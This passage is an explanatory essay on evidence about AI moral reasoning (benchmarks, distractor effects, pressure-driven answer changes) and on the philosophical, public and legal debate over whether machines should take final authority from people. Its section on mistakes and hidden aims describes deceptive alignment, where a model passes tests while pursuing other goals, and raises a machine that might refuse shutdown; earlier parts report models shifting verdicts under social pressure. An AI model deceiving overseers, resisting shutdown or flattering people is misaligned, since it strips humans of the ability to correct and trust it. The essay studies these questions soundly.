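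| Model | Score for its essays | Expert content captured in its lists |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6% |
| Four small, older models | 53.5–58.4 | 81.2–86.2% |

Models also raised points that the experts had missed. Across 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 2.26 points that only the model made for every point that only the experts made. They had chosen dilemmas where the experts' lists seemed to contain the most unique content, which should have favoured the experts.

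Under the benchmark's own instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include and not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 judged that many of the experts' criteria broke this rule and proposed new wording, which a second model reviewed. The process changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score rose by 18.4 points to 89.3.

This is a good reason not to treat the original scores as proof of incompetence. A smaller test in *MoReBench* also supports this caution. Experts wrote essays of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas, and even the essays meant to be high quality averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1.

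The evidence that models are competent is weaker. The small models' essays scored far below those of the strongest models, yet their lists covered nearly as much of the experts' content. Zhu and Lazar infer that small models have the moral knowledge too. But the test barely separates the weakest models from the strongest, so it may just be easy, perhaps because a long list of general points matches almost anything. Researchers could check this by comparing each model's list with the experts' list for a different dilemma. If the match were still high, most of the original match would be generic.

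AI judges also did much of the marking. GPT-5.4 helped to decide which points were unique to each side, and it also scored best, with 4.44 unique points for every one from the experts. About 45% of the models' extra points came under "practical wisdom or framing", which includes presenting a dilemma fairly and suggesting practical steps. Zhu and Lazar accept that some people would not count these as moral considerations. Leaving out that category and the one for admitting uncertainty lowers the ratio from 2.26 to about 1.4. The experts had slightly more unique points than the models on consequences, harms and benefits. The higher scores after rewriting are also hard to interpret, because a more general criterion is easier to meet even if nothing was wrong with the original.

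*Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) objects that MoReBench can reward a model for listing considerations without using them to reach its conclusion. The objection applies even more strongly to a test of writing lists. Two judges can both list harm and still disagree, because one adds up the harm to everyone while the other refuses to use a person as a mere means, whatever the total. Zhu and Lazar think their results also show some ability to weigh considerations, but concede that their method can't check whether a recommendation follows from the reasons. The models' lists are good evidence that models can notice what matters in a well-prepared dilemma, but little evidence of how well they weigh it. Lazar also worked on the test with buried facts, and both researchers accept that a model could write excellent lists and still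 fail in a messier situation.

### Verdicts that change for no good reason

If an irrelevant detail changes a moral verdict, that is a fault whatever the right answer is. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short irrelevant stories, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. In dilemmas with no clear answer, the stories shifted the probability that a model would choose a given option by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Unpleasant stories made one small model about 30 points less likely to choose the right action even in clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Another small model became 48 points more likely to call everyday behaviour wrong.

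Emotion explains only part of this. In the clear cases, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the right action by at most 9 points more than neutral stories did, so most of the 30-point fall came from adding irrelevant text of any kind. That is still a problem for an office whose files contain a lot of irrelevant text. The most extreme results came from small models, but GPT-4.1, a much larger model, also shifted by at least 10 points in the dilemmas.

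Models' moral judgements can also depend on wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that models showed "amplified" biases in moral decisions. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, explains that the models favoured inaction and tended to answer "no" even when rewording the question left the situation logically identical. Such a model might answer "no" both to closing a street to cars and to keeping it open.

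Models also change their answers under pressure. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine older models that experts or most people favoured one of two answers, without giving any reason. On factual questions, the models switched from wrong answers to right ones more often (40%) than from right to wrong (32%). On moral questions, both rates were about 37%. However, the models had at first got only half of the moral questions right, no better than chance. If a model's first answer is unrelated to which option is right, pressure should change right and wrong answers at about the same rate. The result therefore doesn't show that a model with sound moral views would abandon them.

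Newer models seem more selective about which arguments sway them. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas with a seven-point scale between two options. After reading an argument for a position near their own, the models moved 30–50% of the way towards it, compared with only 7–24% for distant positions. In simulated discussions, the more capable models resisted a majority but yielded when all three other participants disagreed with them. Classic conformity experiments found much the same in people.

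### Can models rank values consistently?

A single judge should not rank one wrong as worse than a second, the second as worse than a third, and the third as worse than the first, although majority votes can produce such cycles. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models for this kind of consistency between January and April 2026. They asked each model which of two examples was worse, covering all 21 possible pairs of seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. They repeated the questions at six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which produced 60 sets of answers across the five models.

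In 36 of the 60 sets, the answers fitted a single ranking. A model that chose at random in each pair would manage this in about one set in 400. But only eight sets gave a decisive ranking, meaning that the model gave at least 90% probability to its choice in every pair. Swapping the examples changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 did best, with a consistent ranking in ten of its 12 sets and a decisive one in six.

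Once the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, much as most people rank them. For at least three of those four, however, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any of the model's separate sets of answers. A public body that saw only the averages would think it was buying a model with stable values.

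Wasson and colleagues use this test to help distinguish moral performance, which means giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The difference matters most in unfamiliar cases, because a model that repeats the usual answer performs well until it's given a case where that answer is wrong. A stable ranking wouldn't prove competence, because a model could produce one by a process that has nothing to do with morality. But if the ranking depends on which example comes first, it's hard to say that the model has weighed the values.

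The test is seriously limited because the researchers read each choice from the probabilities of the model's first word, with reasoning switched off, which is like demanding a snap answer from a person. Reasoning may well make models' rankings steadier, but this study didn't test that. The researchers also had to leave out Anthropic's Claude because its first-word probabilities aren't available.

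### How far "machines cannot do it" still goes

People have many of the same faults as machines. The order of cases and the wording of a question can change people's moral judgements, and Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether such effects are larger in machines. Some experiments found that people were more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, although Shaw and colleagues note that critics dispute this kind of evidence. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found that both people and early models were more willing to sacrifice one person for five when they didn't have to do it with their own hands. People asked repeatedly about the same kidney patients sometimes changed their answers. People may be better than machines at ranking wrongs. An earlier study found that people's choices could be consistent, but it did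 not compare them with those of today's models.

A machine's inconsistencies are easier to catch than a person's. An office can give a model every case twice, with the options swapped, and pass the case to a person if the verdict changes. This test is harder to run on a caseworker, who would remember the first answer. But a single model's bias can push every case in the same direction, while the effects of a hundred caseworkers' moods partly cancel out.

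Some models can now notice what matters in a well-described dilemma and produce a verdict that readers find defensible. The claim that machines cannot make moral judgements has more support when nobody has sorted the facts, or when values are so closely balanced that rewording the question changes the answer. In those cases, a public body has good reason to have people look for what the file leaves out and not to let a model decide alone. These reasons depend on the particular model, and a better one could remove them within months.

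The evidence doesn't show that machines would make better public decisions either. Kilov and colleagues used dilemmas between individuals to keep questions about law, institutions and political legitimacy out of the results. Advising someone about a friend's cooking is very different from deciding how much a city should pay to spare a pupil an early start.

A council that keeps such decisions because it thinks a machine would make them badly should be willing to test the machine and accept the result. If it would still refuse to hand them over to a machine that passed, its real reason is something else, such as the residents' right to decide for themselves.

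## If a machine judged better, why should people keep the final say?

Suppose a machine has advised a city council for ten years on which roads to mend, which families to visit and how much to spend to spare a pupil an early start. Every time the council overruled it, even the councillors later regretted doing so. If the council still refuses to hand over these decisions, it needs a reason that holds even when the machine is the better judge.

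Philosophers first debated whether people with better judgement should rule. Epistocracy is rule by those most likely to decide correctly, and its defenders usually have experts or well-informed voters in mind. Algocracy is rule by algorithms. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, combines the two in "AI epistocracy", rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any person or group.

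### The case for machine rule

The argument has three premises:

1. Some political decisions are better than others.
2. A machine could find the better ones more reliably than people can.
3. Authority should go to whoever decides best.

Anyone who denies the first claim has to say that abolishing slavery improved nothing. The second is a prediction about technology, which we can grant here to see what follows. The third is the most disputed, yet many supporters of democracy accept a version of it. They think good results justify a system of rule, and they defend democracy because it tends to protect rights, keep the peace and spread prosperity. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman argues that if a machine could achieve better results, and engineers had dealt with its biases and its vulnerability to hackers, these people would have to regard handing over political decisions to it as a moral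 obligation. Lechterman's imaginary "algocrat" would read everything in the world's digital libraries and govern by its own judgement of justice and the common good, not just by adding up preferences.

The case for giving the machine the final say is strongest when it starts from the people whom bad decisions harm. Suppose a committee writes the rules for allocating lungs, and 50 more patients die each year under its rules than would die under the machine's, which the committee's own members agree are better. The widow of one of those patients can fairly ask what her husband died for. The committee's good intentions don't excuse it, just as they wouldn't excuse a surgeon who used an outdated technique when a safer one was available. On this view, officials owe people the best available methods as well as their best efforts, and they need an exceptional reason to refuse a method that is provably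 better. Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy in *Against Democracy* (2016), treats such complaints as a matter of rights. He argues that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's liberty or property, or to seriously damage their prospects, through an incompetent decision.

Letting officials consult the machine but keep a veto would satisfy a duty to take good advice seriously, but it would not answer the widow's complaint. People who can overrule a more accurate machine often do so in the wrong cases, as happened in the experiments with human approvers, and her complaint applies to every patient who dies because of a mistaken veto. Anyone who wants people to keep the final say therefore has to explain why patients should bear that risk.

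### "What makes you boss?"

The American philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. Estlund writes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund calls this inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor might know better than a patient what the patient should eat, but has no right to lock the patient's fridge.

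The argument for expert rule therefore needs a further premise that connects knowledge to authority. Estlund thinks this premise must be acceptable to every reasonable person subject to the experts' power. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, published by Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund argued that some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists or college graduates decide better. If those doubts are reasonable, even if mistaken, expertise can't justify the experts' power to the people who hold them.

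Caplan replied that a majority bosses people around too. Estlund answered in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that some bosses can be legitimate and that "What makes you boss?" is a real question that sometimes has a good answer. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan thinks Estlund's test is too strict, because reasonable people can also object to democracy and to every other plausible system. Estlund defends majority rule because it places no citizen above any other and so needs less justification.

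That defence is weaker against a machine than against a panel of economists. Giving graduates extra votes implies that everyone else's judgement counts for less, whereas a machine could treat all citizens alike. As Lechterman points out, it would not live among them or demand privileges. Donahue also concludes that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by AI.

In another answer to Estlund, which Caplan praises in the blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan argues that ignorance and irrationality can disqualify people from power even if expertise entitles nobody to it. A defendant can object to a jury that slept through the trial without claiming that a law professor should decide the case. However, disqualifying bad judges doesn't give a good one authority. Many ordinary councils will meet a standard of adequate competence. Everybody would fail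 once the machine is good enough only if the standard were being the best judge available, and that standard assumes that authority should go to the best judge, which is what Estlund denies.

The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a more promising way to connect knowledge to authority. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains that for Raz an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. A driver who gets home sooner by following a navigation app doesn't need to know how it works, as long as they can check the arrival times. Rost adds that this applies only where people can judge the authority's record for themselves. Residents can check whether the buses ran on time, but they could check whether the machine put the right value on a child's sleep only if they already knew the right value.

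Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that obeying an expert helps only if it is easier to identify the right expert and follow the instructions than to work out the answer. In a society with many moral outlooks, people may have no reliable way to choose an expert, or may choose different ones, so no expert gains authority over everybody. Suppose one company's machine uses a value of $300 for sparing a pupil an early start, and another company's uses $900. A council that can't decide between those figures has no way to choose which machine to obey.

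Another reply is that the options may depend on who decides. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that Estlund's objection does not rule out some forms of epistocracy, but that a worse judge with better options can still do better. Suppose a city governs itself, and because it does, volunteers are willing to walk children to school. Its best possible plan is worth 80 points, and its council finds one worth 75. If a machine governs instead, the volunteers stay at home, the best remaining plan is worth 70, and the machine finds it. The council does better here, but this is still an argument about results, so it would fail if the machine got the better result even without the volunteers.

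Estlund has shown that the machine's defenders need more than proof of its expertise to justify giving it the final say. In her complaint, the widow tries to give a further reason by appealing to what patients are owed.

### Reasons that nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher adapts Estlund's worry to algorithms. He argues that public decisions lose legitimacy when they depend on algorithms in ways that leave people little chance to understand them or take part. He considers two remedies: resisting such systems by keeping them out of public decisions, or accommodating them by finding ways to keep up with them. He doubts that either will work without endangering other things we value about social decision-making.

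Few people could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, but some people outside the bank understand its reasoning and can challenge it. This answers the obvious objection that people already live under rules they can't follow. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) argues similarly that researchers can rely on a human expert because somebody in the community understands the matter and others can question that person, whereas nobody may understand an AI's result. A language model might explain its own decisions better than the bank does, but its explanation also has to give the reasons that actually produced the decision. If a machine could defend any of three timetables equally well, residents couldn't learn from its defence of one why it chose that one.

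Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks Danaher oversimplifies the problem. For Volkov, opacity makes rule illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of duties owed to the public and of the public's rights. A minister who closes a hospital and hides the reasons, for example, breaches a duty to account for the use of power and denies patients a fair chance to challenge the closure. A machine doesn't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so its opacity doesn't breach any. Volkov concludes that opponents of machine rule can't simply borrow the standards for human rulers and have to find new grounds, not that machine rule is legitimate.

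One reply is that the duties fall on the people who install the machine. A council that lets a machine close hospitals still owes patients an account, and "it is usually right" is a weak one. But if the council gave up all control over the machine, there might be nobody left who owed patients anything. Volkov's own premise could then support a new objection, that people are worse off under a ruler that can't answer to them. Engineers might retrain the machine or switch it off, but that is different from holding someone responsible. This could change in the long run. Heidari and Mohseni note that communities decide whom they can hold responsible and have changed their minds about this before.

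### Authorising a decision

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines a machine called Landru, named after a computer that runs a society in *Star Trek*. Landru learns what people want from surveys and social media, and most people agree that its policies are far better than the politicians' own. Politicians begin to copy them. One day a politician ignores Landru's advice, with bad results, and the outraged public votes to make its decisions automatic. Slater assumes that Landru governs well and does what people would want if they were fully informed, but its decisions still lack the people's authorisation.

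Slater compares this to an assistant who orders furniture without the employer's permission. The employer can feel wronged even if they would have ordered the same furniture. Slater adds that a community can authorise a decision only if its members know enough about it. A machine may therefore write policies, as long as people can understand and then approve them, perhaps by a vote.

It is less clear how much people need to understand. Patients can consent to an operation without knowing how the anaesthetic works, as long as they know its purpose, its risks and the alternatives. By that standard, residents could authorise a timetable if they knew what it cost, which children would have to get up early and what other timetables the city had turned down. A good machine could probably explain this better than an official, so Slater's condition may rule out less than it seems.

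A harder problem is that a city is made up of many people, who can disagree. If 51% of residents approve Landru's budget, it also binds the other 49%, who didn't authorise it. But their votes counted as much as anyone else's, and that equal say seems to justify the result to them better than the idea that they authorised it.

### A people's moral achievements

Donahue objects that any epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, gives a people, as opposed to individuals, too little opportunity to build a record of moral achievement. Imagine two countries that end slavery. In one, campaigners spend 50 years winning over the public, and parliament finally passes a law. In the other, a machine orders abolition and everybody obeys. Individuals in the second country can still be brave or kind, but only the first country's people have achieved abolition together. Donahue sees this as a reason to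 value democracy however good machines become at finding the right decision.

The most serious objection is that the slaves would remain enslaved for those 50 years so that other people could have their achievement. It's also unclear how many decisions a people has to make to build a worthwhile record. A country might keep a few great questions for itself and hand over the rest. Donahue's argument gives it a reason to keep some important choices, but hardly a reason to leave people in urgent need without help.

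Lechterman considers a similar idea, that people could feel alienated from a society they had no part in making, even if it served their interests. Lechterman admits that many might accept that alienation in exchange for far less injustice.

### Values that people have not yet formed

All these replies are compatible with the machine knowing what is best, but there may be no complete set of values for it to know. Heidari and Mohseni argue that communities form their values partly by deliberating, so a machine that chose for them would bypass the process by which they decide what they care about. They compare this to an election, where even a perfect prediction of the winner would not replace the vote. Enríquez and colleagues cite studies of organised public discussions in which participants changed their views in response to evidence and recognised concerns they had not considered.

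A machine could try to predict where a discussion would end. Suppose it simulates 100 debates about a school timetable. Residents put young children first in 60 of them and teenagers first in 40, depending on who speaks early and whose story people remember. The simulations provide a lot of information about the city, but they don't show a settled priority. If the machine picks the more common result, it makes the choice for the residents. This objection would be much weaker if all 100 debates ended the same way, though Heidari and Mohseni would still say that the decision's authority comes from people actually deliberating and voting.

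Real councils often deliberate badly or hear from only a few residents. Heidari and Mohseni accept a similar criticism of how funders choose research questions, but reply that it's a reason to include more people. Lechterman's algocrat is a harder case, because its task would be to determine what justice requires, not just what the community values. A majority can deliberate sincerely and still decide to persecute a minority. The argument therefore works best where a community may choose among several acceptable answers. How much weight to give a child's sleep is probably such a question, but whether to jail an innocent person is not.

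### Mistakes, hidden aims and owners

In practice, people also have to decide whether to believe that the machine judges better, and a machine that governs for decades has many chances to go wrong. Suppose it has a 1% chance each year of developing a serious fault that its own checks miss. The chance of at least one such fault in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If people can spot and reverse the fault within a year, they suffer at most a year of bad decisions, but if they have lost the power or skill to do so, the damage continues. The American organ network could correct its lung formula because people were watching the results by blood type. Heidari and Mohseni argue that such checks must not depend entirely on the system they check.

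A good record doesn't prove that a machine has good aims, either. Rost describes deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its makers' goals during tests but pursues different ones in use. A machine that shares people's values and one that has only learned to pass tests could have identical records for years. To tell them apart, people would need to see how the machine reaches its decisions. Rost reports that current methods can pick out individual features inside large models but don't explain how the models reach decisions.

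It also matters who gives the machine its instructions. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that companies could direct AI agents to enforce some laws and ignore others for commercial gain, and that authoritarian governments could use them to suppress dissent. More obedient machines would make this worse, because they would carry out cruel orders that soldiers and clerks sometimes refuse. A machine that refused improper orders would be safer in the hands of a tyrant, but people would then have to trust it to judge which orders were improper, even when the order was to shut down.

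### What better technology would change

| Objection | Effect of better technology |
|---|---|
| The machine may make mistakes that nobody notices | Weaker as machines and independent checks improve |
| It may have hidden aims | Lapses if people can verify its aims |
| Nobody can follow its reasons | Weaker if it explains itself accurately, but remains if some decisions are too complex for anyone |
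| Its controllers gain too much power | Remains, and may get stronger |
| It can't be answerable | Remains unless communities come to hold machines responsible |
| Expertise gives no right to rule | Remains |
| People must authorise decisions, form their own values and achieve things together | Remains |

Heidari and Mohseni make a similar distinction in science. If people could verify that an AI shared their aims, they would have less need to check its work, but human understanding and self-determination would matter as much as before.

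Rost's analysis suggests that better institutions would not be enough either. Rost imagines giving limited authority to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and finds that the arrangement fails four of six requirements, which include accountability and people's ability to correct or shut down the machine. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, by keeping the machine's authority within limits and by helping the arrangement cope with shocks. Rost thinks the other two need new political theory. One is that citizens could not follow the machine's reasons. The other is domination, which the philosopher Philip Pettit defines as being subject to someone's uncontrolled power to interfere, even if they never use it. A more benevolent machine would still have that power over people, as a kind master does over a slave.

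An objection can be weak even if it still applies after the technology improves. The widow's complaint also still applies, and it gets stronger as the machine improves, because each refusal to use the machine then leads to more deaths.

### Handing over by vote

Suppose residents vote to let the machine decide and can take that power back with another vote. This would answer Estlund's question, because the machine's authority would come from the vote rather than from its expertise. Democracies already delegate decisions to central banks and courts. Residents would also keep final moral authority, so the machine would be more their agent than their ruler.

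However, they also need to be able to use that authority. Rost explains that delegation normally works because those who delegate can monitor the agent, assess its work and dismiss it. That would be hard with a superintelligence, which would understand voters far better than they understood it. Residents would need information about its results from sources it didn't control. They would also need people who still knew how to plan a timetable, because a city that had trained no planners for 20 years couldn't take the job back even if residents voted to. The machine would have to stay out of the campaign, because it could be the most persuasive speaker. Someone independent of its owner would also have to be able to switch it off.

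Voters in 2030 also can't authorise a government on behalf of people who will come of age in 2050. One solution is for the delegation to lapse every five years unless voters renew it. A permanent handover would be much harder to justify, because voters would be using their right to vote to give up that right for good. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in *On Liberty* (1859) that freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because the sale destroys the freedom that would justify it.

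Some objections remain even if the machine's mandate is renewable. Slater observes that an employer who has told an assistant to decide everything may still feel that something is missing. Citizens who voted only on whether to keep the machine would have few shared moral achievements, and might stop holding the discussions in which they work out what they value. These are reasons to delegate narrowly. For example, a city could let a machine run the whole bus timetable while the council kept the power to set the charge for an early start.

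If the residents agree that the machine's rules are better and would save 50 lives a year, they ought to adopt them, and the widow is right to blame them if they don't. But the decision is still theirs, just as voters have the right to elect a bad mayor. Her complaint is much weaker if "better" only means that the machine ranks younger patients above older ones and the community doesn't, because then nobody has shown that the residents made a mistake.

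### The handover dispute of 2026

In late 2026, people who build AI argued publicly about whether machines would, and should, take over from people. In an October lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI would take increasing control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports Ball's view that people expect this because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good.

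Some people think giving a machine the final say could be good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that, and what part the consent of most of humanity would play.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on the news site Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Mills also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had favoured giving AI "life-critical" decisions, but had said that in many other cases people would want to stay in charge even if they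 decided worse. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei rejected the idea of a handover the same day. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling government by AI "a terrible idea" and describing a "mixed" view of letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements.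 The blog post *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful but not sharp. Planning a bus timetable from start to finish is a task, but if the council hasn't set how much children's sleep should count, the machine decides that too. A society that delegates one task after another, as the politicians do with Landru, could hand over much of its government before anyone voted on it.

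On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They don't think solving alignment would be enough, because people might be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen if a company exceeded it.

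If superintelligence could cure diseases sooner, refusing to build it would give far more people the widow's complaint. Mowshowitz still thinks that not building it is the only known option less bad than handing over control. He also thinks the companies have no worked-out plan for keeping people in control once it exists.

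## Which decisions do the public and the law reserve for people?

OpenAI's leaders want people to keep control of humanity's future. Most people face the question of human control in narrower decisions, such as whether a machine may refuse them a loan or keep them in jail. Surveys and laws differ on which of these decisions need a person.

### What people say they want

The best-known experiments found that people strongly disliked machines making moral decisions. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, 2018) reports nine studies on choices in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants preferred a human decision-maker even when the machine's decision turned out well, apparently because they thought a machine could not fully think or feel. They objected less when the machine only advised a person or seemed more expert, but the aversion was hard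 to eliminate. Few people in 2018 had talked to a capable AI system, so opinions may have changed since.

Three years later, a survey by IE University in Spain seemed to find the opposite. Lechterman reports that 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. So did more than 75% of respondents in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain.

More recent experiments in *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* looked at cases where people have no firm opinion. Participants judged an employee's refusal to help a colleague known for being selfish, and most rated it neither good nor bad. In the first experiment, they then saw a manager's verdict on the refusal, and accepted it about equally whether the manager was a person or an AI. In the second, participants compared a human manager and an AI manager who disagreed. They favoured the AI when it approved of the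 refusal and the human condemned it, but favoured neither when the verdicts were swapped.

The researchers suggest that a human manager who approves of the refusal may seem to endorse revenge, while an AI that approves seems to be applying a rule. They didn't measure what participants suspected. The preference also appeared in only one version of the comparison and could easily disappear if the study were repeated.

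Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from whom they asked people to compare machines with, since doctors are usually more respected than politicians. The wording of the questions also matters. CNBC's *More than half of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI, study says* (2021) reports that the IE question was about giving some seats in the national parliament to an AI. Someone could welcome a few AI members among hundreds of people and still refuse to let a machine alone decide on a war.

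Distrust of current politicians probably explains part of the support, but it can't explain all of it. Chinese respondents usually report high trust in their government, yet they were the most supportive of bringing in AI. They may be more optimistic about technology, or more careful about what they tell pollsters.

People also treat advice differently from a decision. The manager's verdict on the unhelpful employee had no consequences for anyone, so participants lost nothing by accepting it from an AI. The Germans surveyed about online deliberation similarly distinguished between tasks, and minded AI checking facts less than AI organising their arguments. Researchers would learn more by describing one decision, including who makes it now and how often they get it wrong, and then asking separately about letting a machine advise and letting it decide.

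### Four rules

Lawmakers have to be more specific than pollsters. Of the four rules below, only the EU's data protection rule applied in December 2026.

| Rule | Decision covered | What a person must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (since 2018) | A fully automated decision about someone, with legal or similarly significant effects | Take a real part in the decision, unless a contract, a law or the person's consent allows full automation | Data protection authorities and courts |
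| Article 14 of the EU AI Act (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Use of a "high-risk" AI system, for example in hiring, benefits or policing | Oversee the system, with the ability to override or stop it | National market surveillance authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
| India's draft rules on AI in courts (June 2026) | Every court ruling | Decide the case, treating AI output as advice | Committees of judges, with yearly audits |
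| US–China commitment (November 2026) | "Major" military operations | Be "involved" | Nobody named |

Where a contract or consent allows a fully automated decision, Article 22 of the GDPR still requires the organisation to let the person affected ask for a human to step in, put their side and contest the result. The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by having a clerk click "approve". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the rules to let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

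*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) describes a program called HART, which police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers had the final say on whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, but they often followed the rating. Where staff rely this heavily on a recommendation, the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, advises organisations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

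Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, reverse an output and stop the system, but it doesn't reserve any decision for a person. It goes further only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Human oversight can fail, as the experiments on approvers showed. While the Act was still a proposal, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine called for randomised trials of oversight in each high-risk use, but the final Act doesn't require them.

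Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed it a few weeks beforehand. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives a committee time to write the technical standards. Under a rule reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a system already on the market must comply only once its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that bought a program in early 2027 could therefore use it for more than three years before Article 14 applied.

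The authorities that will enforce these duties already have their powers. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, puts the AI Office in sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It makes exceptions for AI used in the administration of justice and for certain systems that police and border authorities provide. National authorities will therefore check some of the uses with the most serious consequences.

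India's draft is much stricter. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) would leave all questions of law, fact and justice to judges, and an official who made a bad decision could not blame the AI. The draft would ban risk scores in court, whether for bail, reoffending or witness credibility, and no authority could relax the ban. For other work, courts would have to presume in favour of adopting AI and give written reasons for refusing it.

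The draft's gaps are in its less prominent provisions. An officer may skip checking an AI's output if they record their reasons, and a tool for administrative work can get a certificate that replaces case-by-case checks. Permitted uses include scheduling hearings and deciding which cases come first, which can matter as much as a ruling to a defendant waiting in jail.

The military commitment is the vaguest of the four. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone strike on a single vehicle might fall under the first description and not the second. AsiaOne's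 report relies on Bessent's remarks and doesn't quote the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The White House issued a statement when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*.

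"Involved" could also mean very little. The Parliament Magazine reports that the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in the United States in 2018 had a human operator on board, but alerted her only 0.2 seconds before the collision.

### The tests behind the rules

These rules are based on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, whether the decision affects somebody's rights, whether it depends on values that people dispute, and whether the person affected can appeal.

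The EU AI Act uses several of these tests explicitly. Before adding a new use to the high-risk list, the European Commission must consider how severe the harm could be, how easily the result could be reversed and what redress people have. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse. Article 22 of the GDPR relies on how significant a decision's effects are and on the chance to contest it. Bessent's word "major" is a test of severity, but it has no threshold.

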